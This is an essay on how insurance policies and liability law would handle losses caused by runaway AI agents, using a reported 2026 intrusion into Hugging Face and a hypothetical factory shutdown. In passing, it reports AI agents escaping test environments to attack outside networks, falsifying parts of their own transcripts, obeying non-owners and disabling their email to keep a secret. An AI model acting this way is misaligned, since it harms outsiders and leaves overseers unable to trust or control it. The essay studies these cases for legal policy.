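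By that reasoning, a claim that a company failed to supervise its AI agent arises out of AI, even if the real mistake was a manager's. But there must be some limit. If an employee used a chatbot to schedule a meeting and a visitor slipped on the way in, the visitor would not have been there without the chatbot, yet few judges would apply the exclusion. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI claims with others.

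Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley wrote what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as applying to AI use "by any person or entity". If shareholders sued a company's directors over poor security after a break-in, the insurer could refuse to pay because the burglar had used AI, even if the directors never had.

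It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but his company stood to gain business from companies that lost their cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. According to Hinton, the research organization RAND found that most insurers still did not mention AI at all. If RAND is right, Lewin-Smith's prediction was much too high.

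### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, which cover risks such as a model that performs worse than promised, false output and intellectual property infringement. Testudo's policy covers a customer's liability for injuries, property damage, financial loss and disclosure of data caused by AI outputs.

These policies suit a company whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice better than a company whose agent breaks into a network. An agent's commands are arguably outputs, but the Testudo cover for injury and property damage concerns people who relied on or interacted with an output, and Hugging Face did not rely on anything OpenAI's agents produced.

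Testudo also declined to insure AI developers at first, saying that traditional policies for technology companies already covered them. Those policies may cover a faulty product, but it is less clear that they cover a test that goes wrong.

### A loss like Hugging Face's

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published its insurance policies for the July 2026 intrusion. We can still show how the new wording works by assuming that each company had a general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion and a cyber policy with Coalition's amendment. The amendment's exact effect would depend on the rest of the policy, which Coalition's announcement does not reproduce.

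| | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, the developer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability with CG 40 47 | No cover for its own clean-up, and the insurer could refuse customers' claims | The insurer could refuse any claim by Hugging Face |
| Cyber with Coalition's amendment | Probably covers investigation and recovery | Probably covers its own clean-up, but Hugging Face's claim is doubtful |

General liability insurance covers claims by others, so it would not have paid for Hugging Face's clean-up even without the exclusion. The exclusion could matter if customers sued Hugging Face over the datasets the agents copied. CG 40 47 does not require the policyholder to have used the AI, so the insurer could invoke the exclusion even though the agents were OpenAI's. But the policy might not cover the customers' claims anyway. In 2014 a New York trial judge ruled that Sony's general liability insurance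 did not cover privacy claims over the PlayStation hack, because the hackers, not Sony, had disclosed the data.

Coalition's amendment fits Hugging Face's own loss well because AI caused the security failure and the amendment, as Coalition describes it, does not require a human attacker. The policy would probably pay for outside investigators and rebuilding servers, the main costs Hugging Face reported.

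The insurer could then try to recover its payment from OpenAI. Under subrogation, an insurer that has paid for a loss can usually take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused it. The insurer could therefore sue even if Hugging Face preferred not to sue its customer. But its claim would be no better than Hugging Face's, so the economic loss rule and any settlement between the two companies would still apply.

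OpenAI's position is worse. Standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, but they do count the loss of use of a physical object as property damage. Hugging Face could argue that it lost the use of its servers while it rebuilt them, which gives OpenAI an arguable claim on its insurance. The CG 40 47 exclusion would defeat that claim, because the whole loss arose out of generative AI. The exclusion removes most of the useful cover for a company whose main business is generative AI.

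Under the cyber policy, OpenAI could claim for the attack on its own cloud systems. To insure OpenAI against a claim by Hugging Face, the policy would also have to cover harm to other people's computers. Technology companies often buy errors and omissions insurance for mistakes in the products and services they sell. The insurer could argue that this insurance didn't apply because OpenAI was running an internal test and selling nothing to Hugging Face.

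Section 533 of California's Insurance Code also bars an insurer from paying for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", though not for ordinary negligence. In 2022 an appeals court applied the section to ConAgra, one of the companies in the lead-paint nuisance case. ConAgra's insurers did not have to contribute to the clean-up, because the courts had found that ConAgra's predecessor promoted the paint while knowing about the harm. The stronger California's proof that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, the more likely OpenAI is to have to pay out of its own funds.

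Section 533.5 goes further in cases that the attorney general brings under the Unfair Competition Law. It forbids insurance for fines, penalties and restitution, whatever the policy says, so Beazley's new cover for regulatory breaches could not pay them. OpenAI itself would have to pay any penalties and restitution that California won under that law.

### How far the pattern after NotPetya is repeating

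After NotPetya, insurers and policyholders disputed unclear policy wording, and insurers then added an exclusion and sold separately priced cover for some of what it removed. Lyons compares AI with the earlier problem of "silent cyber", when property and liability policies covered hacking losses because nothing in them excluded such losses, even though insurers had never priced them. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. He thinks the same is happening with AI, but faster.

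Existing policies are certainly unclear about AI agents. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to these agents may be in conventional policies not designed for them, according to a study that Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The study's publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies and insures AI agents, so it benefits if insurers worry about this exposure. The figure is also an estimate of what might happen, since few companies have yet made claims involving AI agents.

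The new war clauses came more than three years after the Merck dispute began, but no dispute about insurance for a runaway AI agent is publicly known to have reached a court. Coalition offered its AI cover in 2024, and ISO introduced its AI exclusions six months before the attack on Hugging Face. The exclusions are therefore a response to fear of losses and to the experience with cyber insurance.

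The AI exclusions are also optional, whereas Lloyd's required a state-attack exclusion in every standalone cyber policy. Insurers are moving in opposite directions on AI, so a company may lose cover under its general liability policy while its cyber insurer promises more. This could leave a gap between the two policies. If an agent injures someone without any failure of computer security, for example, the general liability insurer could rely on its AI exclusion, and many cyber policies do not cover bodily injury.

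ISO's AI exclusions could also help policyholders whose policies lack them. According to PropertyCasualty360, ISO considered AI losses outside the intended scope of general liability policies and added the exclusions to make this clear. PropertyCasualty360 also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce coverage, because nothing specifically excluded these losses before. A company whose policy has no AI exclusion can quote that second statement and argue, as Merck's supporters did, that an insurer that wanted to exclude the loss could have used the available wording.

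The closest equivalent to the Lloyd's requirement would be an exclusion for a failure of one AI model that affects many companies at once. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions for such events. An insurer would have to show that the same model had caused the losses, rather than that a state was involved, and the parties would need to agree on how many companies must be affected. If the exclusion left that number as vague as the state clauses leave "major detrimental impact", policyholders would learn what it meant only after a very large loss.

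## Which liability rule would make someone pay for a runaway agent

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it cannot help a victim who has no valid claim against the policyholder. No court is publicly known to have decided which rule applies when an AI agent damages a stranger's business. The rule could be negligence, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, product liability, or a new rule modelled on an employer's liability for an employee. A hypothetical loss shows how much money depends on which one applies.

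### A loss of $1.05 billion

Suppose an agent leaves its developer's test environment and disables the network of a manufacturer that has never dealt with the developer. The factories stop, and the manufacturer loses $1 billion in production and $50 million of equipment ruined by the sudden stop. The developer has $300 million to pay claims and no insurance that covers them. Losses on this scale are realistic, since a 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for about five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

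Even where the economic loss rule applies, courts usually compensate a victim for income it lost because its own property was damaged. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The court awarded £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for other batches that the factory could not process while the power was off. American courts often make a similar distinction.

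Suppose $200 million of the manufacturer's lost production came from lines with ruined equipment, and $800 million from lines that only lacked a working network. A court that followed *Spartan Steel* would award $250 million. A more generous court might drop the economic loss rule once the victim had shown any property damage, as the West Virginia rule in Princeton's case against Nuance arguably allows. That court would award the full $1.05 billion, but the developer could pay only $300 million, so the manufacturer would receive just $50 million more.

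The table shows the likely awards in a state that follows the *Spartan Steel* approach. The developer would owe the money in every case, because it both built and ran the agent.

| Rule | What the manufacturer must prove | Likely award |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | $250 million |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity | Testing such agents is very dangerous even with care, and that danger caused the harm | $250 million |
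| Product liability | The agent was a product, and a defect in it caused the harm | $250 million |
| Employer-style liability | The agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, as part of its task | Up to $1.05 billion |

### Negligence

Since the intrusions of July 2026, carelessness has been harder to prove than foreseeability, because the developer holds the records of its own tests. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls this "an impossible burden". That is an exaggeration, since a plaintiff can demand records in discovery and OpenAI published a good deal of evidence against itself. But the case has to reach discovery first, and Heritage Valley's did not.

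The main argument for negligence is that a developer can avoid liability by being careful, so useful tests can continue. The main objection is that the victim gets no compensation when a careful test goes wrong. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

Suppose good monitoring cuts the yearly chance of the hypothetical loss from 1% to 0.2%. A developer with good monitoring would owe nothing, although its tests would still cost strangers an average of $2.1 million a year. The developer would also have no financial reason to ask whether it could learn as much from half as many tests.

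### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI, as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger. The law reserves this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities that create large risks for others even when people take care.

Using AI is common, but only a few companies develop frontier AI, so developing it counts as uncommon. It is less clear whether developing it is very dangerous even with care. OpenAI's own figures suggest that its standard safeguards and new monitoring would have greatly reduced the risk to Hugging Face, so a court could refuse to apply the rule, as in the sandblasting case. Weil could reply that even a small remaining chance is a serious risk if the harm could be enormous. That reply is more convincing for an agent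 that could shut down a power grid than for one that steals test data.

Even if Weil is right, his rule would only spare the manufacturer from having to prove carelessness. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm, so the manufacturer probably still could not recover the $800 million.

A statute could change this, but the Future of Life Institute's model bill might not help. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Like California's existing law, it would bar the defense that the AI acted on its own. The hypothetical loss exceeds $1 billion, but only $50 million of it is clearly property damage. The manufacturer would have to rely on existing law unless the factories counted as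 critical infrastructure or the same model had caused enough other damage within 12 months.

The threshold also has the odd effect of treating nearly equal losses very differently. A developer whose agent destroyed $990 million of property would pay only if the victim could prove fault or a defect, but at $1 billion the developer would owe full damages without such proof. A lower threshold would be fairer to victims but would expose developers to many more claims.

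### Product liability

The maker of a defective product is liable to the people it harms, including bystanders, even if they cannot prove negligence. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, so the parties still argue about much of what they would dispute in a negligence case.

The argument for applying this rule to AI is that developers control how a model works. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data and test results. The Institute also acknowledges the main objection, that product liability law developed for tangible goods and has "produced inconsistent results" for software. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent still being tested, because the developer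 has not sold or supplied it to anyone.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, might solve that problem. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would impose liability for defective design that harms a business or a consumer. It defines a developer to include someone who designs a product for "the person's own personal or commercial use", which arguably covers a company testing its own agent.

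The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would not help the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules would address the complaint that victims cannot see inside a developer's lab. But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A worker injured by a malfunctioning machine could claim, but a business could not recover its lost production or even its ruined equipment.

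In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier for both businesses and individuals to prove. The Commission later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the recent incidents, some of which happened during testing, have renewed calls for such a law. For now, a European manufacturer has to rely on national law, which varies widely. French courts, for example, can award damages for purely financial loss under their general rule on fault.

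### Treating the agent like an employee

A delivery company pays for its driver's accidents because the driver was doing its work. The same reasoning could apply to a developer, who chooses an agent's task and benefits from the result. This rule might make the developer pay for the whole loss, because a person who deliberately broke into the manufacturer's network and disabled it would commit a trespass against the manufacturer's property, and courts usually do not apply the economic loss rule to deliberate wrongs.

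An object cannot commit a deliberate trespass, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* found that AI systems are legally objects wherever the law has addressed the question. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A legislature could fix this gap in liability by telling courts to judge an agent's conduct as if it were an employee's.

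An employer can also escape liability if the employee had abandoned the job for purposes of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. A developer would presumably argue that an agent that left its test was on one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way of deciding such cases from the log of the agent's instructions and actions. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
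2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. It was pursuing his goal, but in a way he had not authorized. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who chooses his own methods. The client is generally not liable for those methods, so Yao would place liability on whoever built or deployed an agent with such loose limits.

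If the invented agent attacked the manufacturer to get computing power for its test, it was likewise using an unauthorized means to an assigned goal. If it had dropped the test and pursued something unrelated, Yao would treat the attack as a frolic. Yao would still hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect, because it had built an agent that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

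This is a sensible answer to the frolic defense, but it puts claims against the manufacturer back under product liability and the economic loss rule. The classification also matters little to a victim that never gave the agent any instructions. Yao reports a different conclusion from the law professor David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that advanced AI fits the employer-employee relationship so badly that strict liability may be the only stable rule.

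Yao's proposed standard of care is more useful to a stranger. A reasonable developer would build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk acts, disclose how uncertain their advice is, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs were missing or unreliable, a court could assume they would have counted against whoever controlled them. This assumption would have mattered at OpenAI, where METR found agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The confirmation requirement is less practical, because nobody could read every request from tens of thousands of agents. Yao admits that people may also come to approve requests out of habit.

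### When a deployer shares the fault

In a second version of the loss, a shipping company deploys the developer's agent and switches off the requirement that a person approve high-risk actions. A jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the shipping company 40%, and the court awards the full $1.05 billion. The developer's share is $630 million, but it can pay only $300 million. The shipping company's share is $420 million, and it has $600 million.

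If each defendant owes only its own share, the manufacturer receives $720 million. California makes defendants jointly liable for a victim's financial losses. Under that rule, the manufacturer can collect the developer's unpaid share from the shipping company and receives $900 million. The shipping company then pays $180 million more than its share, and its claim against the bankrupt developer is worthless. Joint liability is hard on a solvent deployer, but without it the manufacturer would bear that $180 million loss despite having done nothing wrong.

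The jury would have trouble setting those percentages. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, point out that a model's provider shapes an agent through training, while the agent's owner shapes it through instructions and permissions. They gave agents email accounts and control of computers, then had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret. If a stranger's message had prompted the attack on the manufacturer, the defendants would blame the stranger as well.

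Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Bloomberg that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Eastland (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address the question.

The Future of Life Institute would exempt deployers from its strict liability rule because smaller companies have little ability to test or fix a model. That is a good reason to exempt a shop that uses a chatbot, but not a company that switches off a safeguard. The exemption would not block ordinary negligence claims, so the manufacturer could still sue the shipping company. If a deployer made an informed decision to relax its control, Yao would count that against the deployer, but would not treat the decision as permission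 for anything the agent might do.

Unlike the hospitals that sued Nuance, the manufacturer never signed a contract limiting what it could recover. But the developer's contract with the shipping company might require the shipping company to reimburse the developer for any claims, so the shipping company would end up paying the developer's $300 million. The model bill would void such terms.

### When the damages exceed what a developer can pay

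A developer with $300 million can lose no more than that, even if it causes a $100 billion disaster. Weil observes in Noema that a company facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes adding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in smaller cases. Under his proposal, a developer that caused a minor accident would also pay for the much larger one it had risked.

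Suppose a developer's tests have a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million intrusion and a 1% chance of causing the $1.05 billion loss, and the developer is fully liable for both. The average harm is $1 million + $10.5 million = $11.5 million a year. But the developer can pay only $300 million for the larger loss, so its own average cost is $1 million + $3 million = $4 million a year. It would save money by not spending $6 million on a precaution that removed both risks.

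If courts added $75 million in punitive damages to every small intrusion, the developer's average cost would rise to 10% × $85 million + 1% × $300 million = $11.5 million. That equals the average harm, so the precaution would be worth buying.

The method fails for the disasters that worry Weil most. If the larger loss were $100 billion, the same calculation would require punitive damages of about $10 billion for each $10 million intrusion, which the developer could not pay. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be a thousand times the compensation.

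Weil acknowledges other limits. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded that developers might prevent small accidents while doing little about catastrophic ones. In the example, a developer could spend $5 million to stop only the small intrusions and save $8.5 million, leaving the 1% risk untouched. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how closely the small and catastrophic risks are connected, which a jury would struggle to estimate. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability works poorly for disasters that give no warning and cannot make one developer pay for pushing its rivals into a race.

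Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". He has a good case when the developer can pay for the loss, since the developer usually knows more about its tests than a regulator does. But his critics are right about losses too large for the developer to pay, such as $100 billion, because a regulator can stop a dangerous test beforehand, while a court can only divide what the developer has left.

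Broad liability could also stop useful work. Yao warns that "radically unpredictable exposure" may discourage innovation or drive companies to more lenient jurisdictions. Suppose a year of tests earns the developer $5 million and reveals flaws that would have cost the public $20 million. With full liability, the developer would cancel the tests because even the $6 million precaution costs more than they would earn, and the public would be worse off. This is a serious objection to full liability for safety tests, whose benefits go largely to others, but making strangers bear the risk is a poor way to subsidize the tests. A government could pay for them or require them instead.

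### Compulsory insurance and a public backstop

If the developer owes $1.05 billion and has $300 million, a $750 million insurance policy would cover the rest. With a 1% yearly chance of the loss, the insurer would pay an average of $7.5 million a year in claims, so the premium would be somewhat higher. A developer would not normally choose to buy this policy, because it would protect the victim more than the developer, so the government would have to require it.

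Compulsory insurance would achieve nothing under a rule that limits the award to $250 million, since the developer can already pay that much. Insurance and broader liability would therefore have to take effect together.

Weil's proposals include both. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February 2026 talk lists insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Yao notes that insurance determines who pays, but can encourage carelessness unless liability depends on good safeguards. If monitoring cut the chance of the loss to 0.2%, expected claims would fall to $1.5 million a year, so an insurer that could verify the monitoring could charge much less.

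Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover, and few existing AI policies clearly cover an agent breaking into an unrelated company's systems. One possible solution is the American system for nuclear power, which requires the operator of a nuclear plant to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total cover available to roughly $16 billion.

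Ten AI developers could do the same on a smaller scale. In the hypothetical case, the developer's $300 million and a $500 million insurance policy would leave $250 million of the loss unpaid, which the ten could cover with $25 million each. Careful developers would object to paying for a careless rival, but they would also have a reason to insist that it monitor its agents.

A public backstop would cover losses too large for insurers. Since 2002, the US government has promised to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, and it currently pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. If AI developers got this protection for free, taxpayers would bear the loss and developers would still have little reason to prevent it. It would be better to charge each developer a fee that rose with the danger of its tests. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that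 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. His position supports charging for a backstop rather than leaving victims without one.

### Existing law or a new statute

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI is safest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agrees. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland. On October 9 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", without saying what would happen if they did not.

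Lawyers told Bloomberg that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to deal with runaway agents. The invented loss supports their view, since existing law would probably leave the manufacturer with at least $750 million of it under any of the four rules, because of either the economic loss rule or the developer's bankruptcy. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should be liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Compulsory insurance illustrates his point, since it is a regulation that helps ensure liable companies can pay damages.

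Members of Congress have proposed several different rules:

- **Negligence.** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
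- **Strict liability.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
- **Protection from liability.** Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers that disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

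The draft SAFE AI Act most closely fits the invented loss. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

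An agent that leaves a test and disables an unrelated manufacturer's factories is a clear case of an unintended action against a third party. Whether the manufacturer could recover its losses would depend on whether the bill's final text covered lost production as well as damaged property, and on whether the developer had to carry insurance. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.
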